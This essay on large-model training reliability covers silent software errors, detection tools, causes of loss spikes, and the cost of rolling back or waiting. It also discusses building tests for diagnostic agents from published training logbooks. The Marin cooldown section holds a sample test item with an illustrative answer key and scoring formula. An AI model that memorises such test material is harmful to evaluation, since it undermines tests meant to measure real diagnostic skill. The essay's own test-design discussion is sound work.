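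The loss looked normal because each GPU kept working with its own copy of the weights. The damage appears only when the copies are merged into one file to use the model or change the layout. The team took ten days to notice the problem and nine more to merge the weights and limit the damage. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the bug in a small model, where merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%.

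Jiang and colleagues also collected 88 silent errors with known causes. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them, and hardware caused 12%. Most of the cases came from public bug reports, so these figures probably overstate software's share of silent errors on a large cluster.

The same team built TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules from training programs that work:

1. It records function calls and changes to the model's state while good example programs run.
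2. It fills in general templates to propose rules, such as "this weight is equal on all GPUs".
3. It checks each proposal against the records. The example rule holds for LayerNorm but fails for the split matrices.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two cases. Here, the framework marks whether tensor parallelism splits a weight, so the rule applies only to weights without that mark.
5. It monitors a new training job and reports any broken rule.

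In BLOOM's case, the copies would have broken this rule as soon as clipping made them differ. The University of Michigan (2025), where the team works, reports that TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step, while existing methods caught two. It also found six unknown bugs in popular libraries. But the 20 errors are a selected sample, and TrainCheck does not check for poor design choices such as a bad learning rate.

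Other tools compare a job with a reference run. *TTrace* (2025) compares intermediate results and allows for rounding. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first operation whose output differs by even one bit. But if both runs use the same faulty code, their results agree.

This matters most for new models, whose code has had little use. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared training code with references such as the model's official release. At Amazon, it found 61 problems in five models on three frameworks, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of these silent problems were in runs that passed the team's checks for stable training.

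In one case, a framework summed certain gradients across eight GPUs twice, making them eight times too large. In another, it loaded some weight matrices with rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell, so the run looked stable.

A third problem came from storing weights only in BF16, without the 32-bit master copy that keeps small updates from being rounded away. Near 0.01, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, far more than a typical update at a learning rate of 0.000005. In the affected run, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not.

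### What an agent would need

Coding agents ran *Plumbline*'s checks and searched for the causes, while a human reviewer approved their plans and confirmed each problem. They traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code. This is good evidence that agents can find silent software errors when they have reliable references and fixed rules for judging results. Wen and colleagues did not test the agents without that support, or test whether they could find a defective chip.

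To tell a defective chip from a bug, an agent would have to repeat the same step on different machines. If the wrong result appears on all of them, the code is the likely cause. If it appears on only one machine, or comes and goes in a deterministic job, the hardware is more likely. To repeat the step, the agent needs the exact checkpoint, data position and random state, and permission to choose the machines.

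The agent also needs a correct result to compare with. For a hardware fault, this can come from a healthy machine running the same code, but a software fault requires an independent implementation or an earlier version that works. Even then, the agent can miss an intermittent fault. If a fault appears in 1% of replays, there is a 37% chance that 100 replays will all be clean.

Testers could build test cases for many silent software errors on a single node. Jiang and colleagues needed only eight GPUs to reproduce the BLOOM bug, and reproducing the loss of small updates to rounding takes only one. Defective chips are harder to obtain, and Ma and colleagues could keep theirs only until the provider repaired them. An agent with a single GPU also can't check a result by repeating the calculation on another GPU. It could use a CPU instead, but that is slow, and ordinary rounding differences could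 hide a small error.

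## Loss spikes and the decision to intervene

A defective chip can make the training loss jump, but the loss also jumps on healthy machines running correct code. Engineers then have to decide whether to let the run continue or restart it from an earlier checkpoint, perhaps with changes. They often don't know the cause, and they seldom learn what the other option would have led to.

### Counting spikes

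A fixed limit on the loss is a poor test for spikes because the normal level falls during training. *K2-V2*, the December 2025 report on a model with 70 billion parameters, instead compares each step with the recent past. If yₜ is the loss at step t and mₜ is the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, then

zₜ = (yₜ − mₜ) ÷ (1.4826 × MADₜ)

where MADₜ is the median distance between the loss and its rolling median in the same window. For normally distributed noise, the factor 1.4826 turns this distance into a standard deviation. A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. If the median loss is 2.00 and the MAD is 0.01, a loss of 2.08 is already a spike. Medians work better than averages here because one huge loss hardly moves them.

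When engineers remove a loss spike by going back to a checkpoint and discarding the training after it, the final loss curve leaves that spike out. The K2-V2 team therefore also counted spikes on the discarded branches, measuring them against the median of the successful run. The vast majority of all spikes fell in the first 40% of training.

In 2026, *K2-Horizon* applied the same detector to six newer models. Here an episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z stays below 2 for three steps. A rollback goes back further than the latest checkpoint.

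| Model | Episodes kept | Episodes on discarded branches | In first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

If spikes were spread evenly, 40% would fall in the first 40% of the run, so most of these models had only slightly more spikes early on. The exception is the 0.9B model, the only one whose learning rate fell steadily during pre-training, as K2-V2's did. The team suspects that a constant high learning rate causes spikes to continue, but the 0.9B model also differs in size and training length.

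In phase 1 of the 375B run, 69% of the episodes were on discarded branches, so they don't appear in the final curve. The count includes repeated attempts at the same steps.

### What makes the loss jump

In the simplest model of a spike, an update overshoots. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. Its gradient is λw, so a plain update gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If the learning rate η is above 2/λ, where λ is the curvature, each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it. On a real loss surface the curvature varies, so the weights may reach a flatter region and recover. In a two-weight example in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), the loss rises tenfold within two steps, then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the limit of 2/η = 2.11. It is not known whether spikes in large runs work this way.

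**Stale Adam averages.** Adam divides each update by √v, and its running average v takes time to catch up if gradients suddenly become k times as large. For gradients that are constant before and after the jump, the update after n steps is larger than normal by the factor

[β₁ⁿ + (1 − β₁ⁿ)k] ÷ √[β₂ⁿ + (1 − β₂ⁿ)k²]

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change. With k = 10, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the factor reaches 5.2 after 17 steps. With β₂ = 0.95 it never exceeds 1.11. This fits earlier studies that Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, cite, in which a lower β₂ removed loss spikes. But the K2-Horizon models used 0.95 and still had spikes, so stale averages are probably not the only cause. *COPUS* (2026) describes a related case, in which spikes follow an increase in batch size because the learning rate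 rises at once while v still reflects the old gradients.

**Growing attention logits.** In attention, the model computes a query vector q for each position and a key vector k for each position it can draw on. The logit

zᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ ÷ √d

where d is the length of the vectors, determines how strongly position i draws on position j. Doubling both the query and the key weights makes the logits four times as large. When the logits become very large, each position draws on almost only one other, and training can fail. In the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 diverged.

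**Rounding of output logits.** The model also computes an output logit for every candidate next token and converts these logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit should leave the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%, and so do −1,025 and −1,024. But near 1,024, neighboring BF16 numbers are 8 apart, so both logits round to −1,024 and the probabilities become 50% and 50%. The error comes from lost precision rather than overflow, since BF16 covers about the same range as 32-bit floating-point numbers.

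Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, found that computing the output layer in BF16 can ruin a run late in training. Under Adam, the average output logit drifts away from zero and rounding errors grow. Models with 28 million parameters trained normally for a long time, then their loss rose and did not recover. At a learning rate of 0.1, this happened in all five runs that used BF16 for the output layer and in none of the five that used 32-bit numbers.

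**Unusual data in a fragile state.** In another model, Chen and colleagues found that the worst prediction during a spike came after a text ending in "Command". The model had to predict "ery", to complete "Commandery", and its loss was 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. The text was harmless, but the model was in a state where it produced extreme outputs.

The K2-Horizon runs also suggest that the training text alone does not determine when loss spikes occur. The 3.7B and 36B models trained on the same batches at every step, with the same peak learning rate, but the 3.7B model had 226 spike episodes and the 36B model had 33.

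Each cause has its own signals:

| Cause | What engineers would see |
|---|---|
| Stale Adam averages | gradients grow within a few steps, for example after a batch-size change |
| Growing attention logits | the largest attention logit rises over many steps |
| Rounding of output logits | the average output logit drifts, and recomputing in 32 bits changes the probabilities |
| Unusual data in a fragile state | a few tokens have extreme losses, but the same text is harmless from another checkpoint |
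| Defective chip | the spike disappears when the same step runs on other machines |

A team that records only the loss and the overall size of the gradient can't separate most of these. The size of the gradient also gives little warning of a spike. In *K2-Horizon*'s 375B run, an increase of one standard deviation in gradient size (on a log scale) over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but gradients 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in an entire run and credits detailed monitoring of the optimizer and the experts, along with the fixes it led to. Without a comparison run, it is hard to know how much the monitoring contributed.

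### The possible interventions

**Waiting** is enough for many loss spikes. In phase 1 of the 375B run, half of the spike episodes that remained in the final run lasted four steps or fewer. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the Ling models, distinguishes these narrow spikes from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to near chance.

The K2-V2 team automated this distinction. Its monitor restarts the job only if every loss in a recent window exceeds one limit and at least one exceeds a second, higher limit. For the 375B model, the window was ten consecutive steps and the limits were 0.97 and 1.2. That monitor ran every 30 minutes, so a job could continue for half an hour after a serious spike.

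Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had about 20 loss spikes during training. According to *COPUS*, the engineers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the batch that seemed to have triggered the spike. The Ling team skips only the affected update and mixes its data into later batches, so the model still trains on it.

Skipping batches may only delay loss spikes. In experiments on small models, Chen and colleagues skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above recent values and restored the earlier optimizer state, but new spikes soon followed. When they instead ignored the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses, the large spikes disappeared, but the model learned less well.

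Engineers can also restart training from an average of several checkpoints. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on a small model in which averaging three checkpoints from before a collapse allowed training to continue on its original course.

When instabilities interrupted the training of OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 model, the engineers lowered the learning rate before restarting. A lower learning rate directly reduces overshooting but also slows learning. In the K2-V2 run, the weights almost stopped changing when the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team kept the rate at 1%.

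Gradient clipping multiplies the gradient by c/‖g‖ when its size ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c. This reduces the influence of one bad batch but does not prevent every spike. Many runs use clipping from the start. In the 375B run, it took effect on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, used QK-clip to prevent excessive attention logits, according to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026). Attention logits are proportional to the dot products of queries and keys, so if the largest logit is S and the limit is τ, multiplying both the query and key weights by √(τ/S) reduces that logit to τ. With S = 400 and τ = 100, both sets of weights are halved.

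Another remedy, qk-layernorm, rescales every query and key vector before the model computes the attention logits. It is easy to include from the start, but adding it mid-run changes the output of every attention layer, so the model has to readjust. PaLM's developers introduced z-loss, which adds a small penalty when the output logits drift. Marin, an open training project, includes z-loss in its 2026 recipe, and Chen and colleagues report that removing it made Marin's test models substantially worse.

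*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that responds to a loss spike by automatically rolling training back a short way and switching to "Anticipatory Routing", in which the router and the rest of the model no longer update in step. After a while it returns to normal training. DeepSeek reports that this avoids spikes with negligible overhead and without making the model worse.

### A spike that kept coming back

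One episode from the 375B run shows why an automatic rule isn't always enough. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the job restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five spiked within the next few steps.

Engineers then restarted the run from step 196,000. This time it got past the steps where the loss had spiked, and so did four later restarts at step 199,500. If the replays used the same text in the same order, the text alone can't have caused the spike. The earlier checkpoint at step 199,500 was probably already in a fragile state.

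The deeper rollback discarded about 3,500 steps, or almost 120 billion tokens of training, but new spikes appeared about 300 steps later and again near step 200,520. The job restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past that point.

The team deliberately set no limit on how many times the monitor can restart from the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back. An agent could take over part of this work by recognizing after two or three failures that another identical restart is unlikely to help.

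### The cost of one decision

Suppose a run like K2-V2's has had a high loss for some time, and the last checkpoint the team trusts is 1,000 steps back. The batch size and layout in *K2-V2* imply 3,200 GPUs. If a step takes 3.6 seconds, repeating 1,000 steps takes an hour, or 3,200 GPU-hours. A ten-minute restart adds 533, so rolling back now takes 3,733 GPU-hours.

The team could instead wait for another 500 steps. Suppose the loss has a 70% chance of recovering by then. If it doesn't, the team has to repeat 1,500 steps and restart, which takes 5,333 GPU-hours. Waiting therefore takes an expected 0.3 × 5,333 = 1,600 extra GPU-hours, less than half of what rolling back now would take. Under these assumptions, waiting uses fewer GPU-hours on average whenever the chance of recovery is above 30%.

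But the loss can recover while the model remains damaged. Let q be the chance that this happens and that the team discovers it only later, when it has to discard 20,000 steps. That would cost 64,533 GPU-hours, so the expected cost of waiting becomes

0.3 × 5,333 + 0.7 × q × 64,533 = 1,600 + 45,173q

| Chance of hidden damage (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,600 GPU-hours | wait |
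| 2% | 2,503 GPU-hours | wait |
| 5% | 3,859 GPU-hours | roll back |
| 10% | 6,117 GPU-hours | roll back |

The best choice changes at q = 4.7%, and nobody seems to have measured q in a large run. The calculation also assumes that a rollback always works. If half of all replays spiked again, and each new rollback used as many GPU-hours as the first, rolling back would use 7,467 GPU-hours on average, which would make waiting more attractive.

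### Why past decisions are hard to judge

Engineers would have to repeat the run from the same point without the intervention to know whether it helped. They seldom do this because it would use thousands of GPUs just to evaluate a decision they have already made.

At step 84,114 of the 375B run, for example, the loss began to rise from about 0.9 and reached 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps, then fell but was still above normal when the branch ended at step 84,547. The run resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same steps without a spike. However, the loss was already falling before the rollback, so it might have recovered without the 2,546 repeated steps.

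Comparing phases also doesn't show what made training more stable. The 375B run needed 13.8 rollbacks per 100,000 steps in phase 1 and 4.6 in phase 2. Between the phases, the team changed the data, discarded Adam's running averages and gradually raised the learning rate again from near zero. Any of these changes might have helped, or the model might have become more stable without them.

Harm can also appear long after the decision, as in the small models that diverged late in training, and the loss does not always reveal it. During later training of the 3.7B model, its scores on a general-knowledge exam and a mathematics exam fell by about 28 and 15 percentage points without a loss spike, but both had recovered by the next test. A grader who looked only at the loss would have missed the drop, and one who tested the model only then would have thought the damage was permanent.

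In a rare control experiment, PaLM's engineers replayed the batches from around a spike, starting from a different checkpoint, and Chen and colleagues report that the spike did not return. This is good evidence that the data alone did not cause the spike, but it doesn't show that skipping the data was necessary. Showing that would require going back to the same checkpoint and comparing runs with and without the skipped batches. Several runs of each kind would be best, since even at step 199,538 one of six attempts got through.

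### Ways to grade an agent

The easiest method is to show an agent the records up to a spike and compare its decision with what the engineers did. But engineers at different companies respond differently, and the recorded decision may have been wrong. A rule that always restarts from the latest checkpoint would also match the K2-Horizon team's decisions most of the time, because this was the team's standard response. The test is more informative if it focuses on the 40 cases in the 375B run in which the team restarted from a checkpoint earlier than the latest.

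Testers could also copy a small run at the moment of a spike and try every option from the same state. With several random seeds per option, they could calculate

regret = average cost of the agent's choice − average cost of the best option

where the cost includes both GPU time and any lasting increase in loss. Averages are important because a good decision can have a bad outcome. In the worked example, waiting fails 30% of the time even when it is the right choice.

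Small forks take little compute. One of the 28-million-parameter runs needs a few GPU-hours, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token. Continuing K2-Horizon's 7B run for 500 steps would take roughly 300 GPU-hours, and testers would need a checkpoint from shortly before the spike, including the optimizer state. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps long term. Keeping a few from just before spikes would make such tests possible.

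Testers can grade a forecast without any intervention. The agent states a probability p that the loss will recover within, say, 500 steps, and receives the penalty (p − o)², where o is 1 if the loss recovers and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% is penalized 0.09 if the loss recovers and 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many spikes, testers can also check whether the loss recovers in about 70% of the cases where the agent forecast 70%.

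Existing logs are a biased source for this test. The final K2-Horizon runs contain 977 spike episodes. The loss recovered after them, since the team would otherwise have discarded those steps, so an agent that always predicts recovery would get a perfect score. On the discarded branches, the team often restarted training before the outcome was clear. A fair test needs spikes that testers let continue whether or not they look harmless, which is practical only in small runs.

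### What small models can show

These tests are useful only if small models fail in the same ways as large ones, and Wortsman and colleagues provide good evidence that some do. They raised the learning rate of small models until training became unstable and reproduced two problems known from large runs: growing attention logits and drifting output logits. The known remedies also worked. With qk-layernorm, for example, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3.

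They also predicted a failure. For each learning rate, they plotted the largest attention logit against model size and fitted a curve. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve put the largest logit of a 4.8-billion-parameter model above the danger level of 10,000. They trained that model without qk-layernorm, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

This suggests that tests on one GPU can reveal something about the stability of large runs. An agent could use a model that fits on one GPU to practice reading the signals, identifying the cause and choosing a remedy.

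However, Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes. Chen and colleagues produced sudden spikes in models with 162 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but they warn that their results may not fully transfer to large models at normal learning rates. Many of their runs used a learning rate of 0.1 or more, at least 125 times the peak rate of K2-Horizon's 0.9B model. They largely eliminated the spikes in their 162-million-parameter model by adding learnable scaling factors to its normalization layers, but many large models already use such factors and still have spikes.

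The frequency of spikes is even harder to predict from small runs. K2-Horizon's 7B model needed 43 rollbacks, while the 32B model, trained on the same batches at half the learning rate, needed 13. A small test can therefore show whether an agent recognizes and fixes a known instability, but it can't provide realistic probabilities for deciding whether to wait or roll back in a particular large run.

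## Training logbooks as material for tests

Small models can't reproduce everything that goes wrong in a large training run, but some teams have published logbooks from their large runs. A tester can pick a failure from a logbook, give an agent only what the engineers knew at the time, and compare its diagnosis with what they learned later. This takes very little GPU time, but the engineers kept these records to run a job or teach others, and making fair tests from them is more difficult than it may seem.

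### What has been published

ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists six public training logbooks and chronicles from 2021 to 2023. The two best known, both from 2022, cover OPT-175B and BLOOM. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced that the team was releasing all its development notes, including a logbook of the day-to-day training. BigScience, the research workshop behind BLOOM, uploaded the raw log of the main run every hour, so anyone could follow it with a short script. It also published the metrics in *tr11-176B-logs* (2022).

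Later projects have released other combinations of material:

| Run | Published from the run itself | Written afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | day-to-day logbook, training code | paper |
| BLOOM | chronicles, raw log, metrics | overview article |
| Marin 32B | discussions, metrics, code, discarded branches | retrospective |
| K2-V2 | training history, training data, weights | report that counts spikes on discarded branches |
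| AuroraGPT | code, write-ups of single jobs | lecture with a failure table |
| Marin 535B | live dashboard, discussions, metrics, loss forecast | article on the model's design |

The last of these, Marin's, is the newest. Marin documented the whole run in public, including a forecast of its loss (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Open Athena claims in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that it is the largest open and live training run in history. The run ended on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, plots the loss at every logged step and marks five planned changes, such as new data mixtures and longer texts.

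### What each record is good for

Notes written during a training run are the best source for a test's question, because they show what the engineers knew, suspected and had not yet measured. Retrospectives are more useful for the answer, since their writers know the outcome. They can contain small errors, and Marin warns that the retrospective on its 8B model, written after the run, may have minor inaccuracies. Foreman's account of the AuroraGPT job that hung after step 37 dates it to Friday, 23 May 2026, but that day was a Saturday.

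Failure tables show how often each kind of test case should appear, but they can't supply the cases themselves. Foreman's table lists 35 manual restarts and more than 100 replaced machines over two months for OPT-175B, without describing any of them. *From Detection to Recovery* covers 224 multi-node sessions over 73 days, in which three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all node exclusions. A realistic set of cases should therefore include machines that fail repeatedly. In the same report, 4 of 12 chains of automatic retries succeeded, but 12 chains are too few to give a precise success rate.

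Sometimes a logbook's dates are enough to calculate something its writers did not report. *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, divides the total arithmetic by the measured speed, which gives about 33 days of computing. Training lasted 63 days by the logbook's dates, though Susan Zhang of the OPT team said 56. The job was therefore running for 52% to 59% of the time.

### A test item from Marin's cooldown

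The following item uses an episode from the training of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. The agent would get this record, cut off shortly after the problem appeared:

- The model is in its cooldown, the last part of training, in which the learning rate falls and the data mixture contains more high-quality text. The cooldown began at step 160,000 and should end at step 192,000.
- Near step 190,000, the training loss moves to a new level and stays there.
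- The validation loss, which the team measures on separate text, has not changed.
- Nobody has changed the data mixture since the cooldown began.
- The metrics, the full configuration and the data-loading code are available.

The agent has to say how likely each possible cause is and what the engineers should check next.

The stable validation loss is the main clue, because damage to the model should have raised it too. The training texts have probably become easier or harder to predict. Since the proportions of the sources are fixed, a likely cause is the order of the texts within each source.

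Marin's retrospective gives the rule that set this order. For a dataset with N blocks of text, step x of the shuffle reads block

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

where a and N have no common factor, so that every block appears exactly once. Suppose N = 1,000, a = 7 and b = 0. The program reads blocks 0, 7, 14 and so on up to 994, then starts again at 1, 8 and 15. Each sweep takes about 143 reads and goes through the dataset from front to back. If the first half of the dataset is easy text and the second half is hard, the program reads about 71 easy blocks in a row, then about 71 hard ones. The order looks scrambled, but the training loss goes through phases.

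Marin's engineers already suspected the shuffle, and the shift made them more confident. They restarted from step 160,000 with a Feistel shuffle, which splits each position's binary digits into halves and mixes them over several rounds. The shift did not return. But they had also replaced much of the mathematics data and added Python code near step 174,000, so the restart supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

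Engineers could first have taken a checkpoint from before the shift and, without training it further, computed its loss on 100 batches from before step 190,000 and 100 from after it. A forward pass takes about a third of the arithmetic of a full training step, so this check uses about as much compute as 67 training steps, while a restarted run needs 30,000 steps to reach the same point.

| Possible cause | Answer key | What the check would show |
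|---|---|---|
| Order of the texts | 75% | the loss differs, and the contents of each source are as intended |
| Wrong or corrupt data | 20% | the loss differs, and some contents are not as intended |
| Damage to the model | 3% | the loss is the same |
| Logging error | 2% | the loss is the same, and recomputing the logged values gives different ones |

The percentages in the answer key are illustrative. In a real test, several engineers would read the complete record independently, and testers would average their estimates. If the agent gives cause i a probability pᵢ and the key gives it kᵢ, the penalty is

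Σ (pᵢ − kᵢ)²

This follows from the squared penalty for forecasts in the previous section. If each cause is the true one with probability kᵢ, the expected penalty is this sum plus a constant that is the same for every agent. An agent that answers 60%, 30%, 5% and 5% gets a penalty of 0.03. One that is certain of the shuffle gets 0.10, because it picks the most likely cause but is more confident than the evidence supports. One that is certain the model is damaged gets 1.54.

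Testers can grade the proposed check separately, by whether its result would help distinguish between the leading causes. "Restart with a new shuffle and new data" would get little credit, because a good result would not show which of the two main causes was responsible.

### When the recorded cause may be wrong

Accounts of a failure tend to become more certain over time. Before the cooldown, the same Marin run had a spike after which the loss did not return to its old level. In a report that Marin created in June and last edited in October, the engineer wrote "I dunno why" about the cause. The later retrospective attributes the instability to the attention layers, because rebuilding the optimizer's memory and switching optimizers had steadied the gradients only briefly. Adding QK-Norm to those layers then ended the spikes. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) states that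 nothing else had helped and that "the model needed architectural support."

The retrospective gives a more complicated account. It reports that earlier measures had softened the spikes, and that the team had accidentally switched off one of those measures for several thousand steps before the worst instability. The June report says recovery after the change took 6.5 billion tokens, while the retrospective says about 10 billion. The blog also makes a stronger claim about the shuffle, saying that the Feistel version fixed it "completely".

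A successful fix is weak evidence about the cause when engineers change several things together. In early training runs at Arcee AI, a US start-up, some experts in its mixture-of-experts model stopped receiving tokens. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that the company introduced a new balancing method and five other measures at once because time was short. The problem went away, but this result doesn't show how much each measure contributed.

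Testers can treat a cause as the only right answer if engineers confirmed it by reproducing the fault or changing one thing at a time. Otherwise, an answer key that gives probabilities for possible causes is fairer. When the cause is unknown, as with the AuroraGPT hang, testers can still grade which check the agent chooses next. They should build the question from dated messages and raw metrics, because even an early account may have been edited later.

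### When the model knows the answer

The OPT and BLOOM records have been public since 2022, so current models have probably trained on them or on articles about them. An agent could then recall the diagnosis instead of working it out, even without internet access.

Testers can check whether a model has memorized an episode by asking about it by name without supplying the record. If the model can describe what happened, they should drop the item. Changing names and step numbers makes recall harder, though a distinctive story may still be recognizable. A better safeguard is to add a matching case with a different answer. In a case matched to the Marin item, the validation loss would rise together with the training loss, which would make damage to the model being trained a much more likely explanation. An agent that has memorized the Marin story would blame the shuffle in both cases.

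A low score doesn't rule out contamination. During Marin's first cooldown, a cached data file accidentally included test questions from GSM8K, a mathematics exam. The model then scored about 22 points below the weakest model in Marin's comparison. Marin's explanation is that the model had learned the questions without the calculation marks that the standard exam includes. The model did much better when the prompt used the format it had seen.

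New logs are the safest test material because models are less likely to have been trained on them. The records of Marin's 535B run date from the second half of 2026, so any model whose training data ends earlier can't have been trained on them. During a live run, testers could even collect an agent's diagnosis before the engineers reach their own, so nobody could leak the answer or shape the question around it. However, testers would have to wait for something to fail, and two weeks into the 535B run, Hall described it as going "almost boringly well".

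### Hints, missing measurements and famous failures

The choice of what to show the agent can give the answer away. If the Marin item included the shuffle formula but no other code, any reader would suspect the shuffle. Testers should supply the whole configuration or let the agent request files one at a time. They can also check whether the answer can be guessed by giving some agents the list of causes without the metrics and seeing whether they do nearly as well as agents given both.

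Another difficulty is that an agent may ask for a measurement nobody took. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a report on an 8-billion-parameter Marin model, describes a loss that began to rise late in the cooldown. To find out why, the team repeated the run, changing only the logging to record the sizes of weights and gradients. In the repeat, the output layer's gradient exploded well before the loss rose. An agent given only the first run's records could not have obtained this measurement, even if it had asked for it.

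When an agent asks for a measurement that is not in the logbook, testers who have the code, data and a checkpoint can rerun the steps, as Marin's team did. Otherwise they can reply that the measurement does not exist and still give the agent credit for a useful request.

This is harder for hangs, because a hung process leaves little evidence unless someone inspects it in time. BLOOM's training hung, not for the first time, during a validation test on 18 May 2022. stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround*, reports that the tool for collecting call stacks from all machines worked perfectly "this time". The stacks led the team to the data loader and a PyTorch bug that was supposed to have been fixed. The team stopped using extra loading processes for validation data but kept them for training, where removing them would have reduced speed. The incident makes a good test item because the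 agent has to ask for the stacks while the job is still frozen.

Published stories also favor dramatic failures that were resolved, so a test built only from them would reward an agent that always finds something wrong. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* covers a wider range, linking many ordinary experiments to their discussions, metrics and conclusions. However, some conclusions name only a remedy, such as the 8B cooldown's conclusion that z-loss can reduce exploding logits. Testers can also sample random stretches of continuous logs, including uneventful stretches, and use failure tables to decide how many cases of each kind to include.

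### Why the largest runs are the least documented

OPT-175B trained on about 1,000 GPUs and BLOOM on about 400. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs and published a table of interruptions, but no comparable logbook. Marin's 535B run is large for an open project, but the model uses only 23 billion parameters per token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, almost six times as many as OPT-175B but only about a fifteenth as many as Llama 3 405B.

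*K2-V2* describes the data, infrastructure and training dynamics of frontier models as increasingly "black boxes". The reason is probably commercial, since a full log would show competitors which data a company used, how it arranged its cluster and which ideas failed. It could also expose weaknesses in the company's systems or the names of its suppliers. Careful editing can hide some of these details, but it is easy to miss one. The OPT logbook calls the cloud provider only "CSP" or "cloud", but the logbook for the smaller OPT models lists the same tools with "azure" in their names.

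Laboratories could make good tests possible by releasing separate incidents rather than whole logs, after a delay, with machine names replaced and the training text left out. For each incident, testers would need the metrics and messages up to the failure, the recent changes to code and settings, the checks engineers made, and the evidence for the final diagnosis. Failed attempts belong in the record too, because they show which explanations the engineers ruled out.

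Replaying a loss spike would also require a checkpoint and the training batches, which is much more to ask for. A full BLOOM checkpoint is 2.3 TB, compared with 329 GB for the 16-bit weights alone, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. For hangs and crashes, the call stacks and communication records would usually be enough, and they reveal much less about the model.

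## Language-model agents that diagnose incidents

Companies use language-model agents to investigate failures in running systems. Researchers have tested these agents mostly on cloud services such as online shops and banking systems. Companies also use agents on training clusters, but most of what is known about those agents comes from the companies that built them.

### Cloud incidents

A cloud application usually consists of many small programs, called services, that send each other requests. In an online shop, a checkout service might call a payment service, which reads from a database. If the database's disk fills up, payments fail, and then checkouts fail. The failed checkouts set off an alert for the checkout service, which is the farthest from the fault.

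To find the root cause, an engineer or agent follows the service graph, a map of which service calls which, and reads the telemetry. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of reasoning errors in such agents, lists logs, metrics and traces as three common kinds of telemetry. Logs are dated messages from each program, metrics are measurements over time, such as processor load, and a trace follows one request through the services.

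OpenRCA, a 2025 benchmark, tests agents on 335 real failures and 68 GB of recorded telemetry. An answer counts only if every part of it is right. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the best model originally solved about 11% of the cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% and no other model. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined the benchmark's own agent and found that it often left some files unread and tended to blame the first anomaly it found.

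Scores on ITBench, IBM's benchmark, have also risen. Jha and colleagues' *ITBench* (2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the scenarios in site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* introduced a new version, on which every frontier model scored below 50%. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page. The two versions have different tasks and scoring, so the rise from 11.4% to 56.2% does not measure progress directly.

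ITBench-AA has 59 incidents. For each one, the agent works from a saved snapshot and names the components responsible. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes an incident in which seven alerts reported high error rates because a human error had taken servers offline. The score is "average precision at full recall", which suggests that an agent has to name every responsible component and loses credit for each wrong one it adds.

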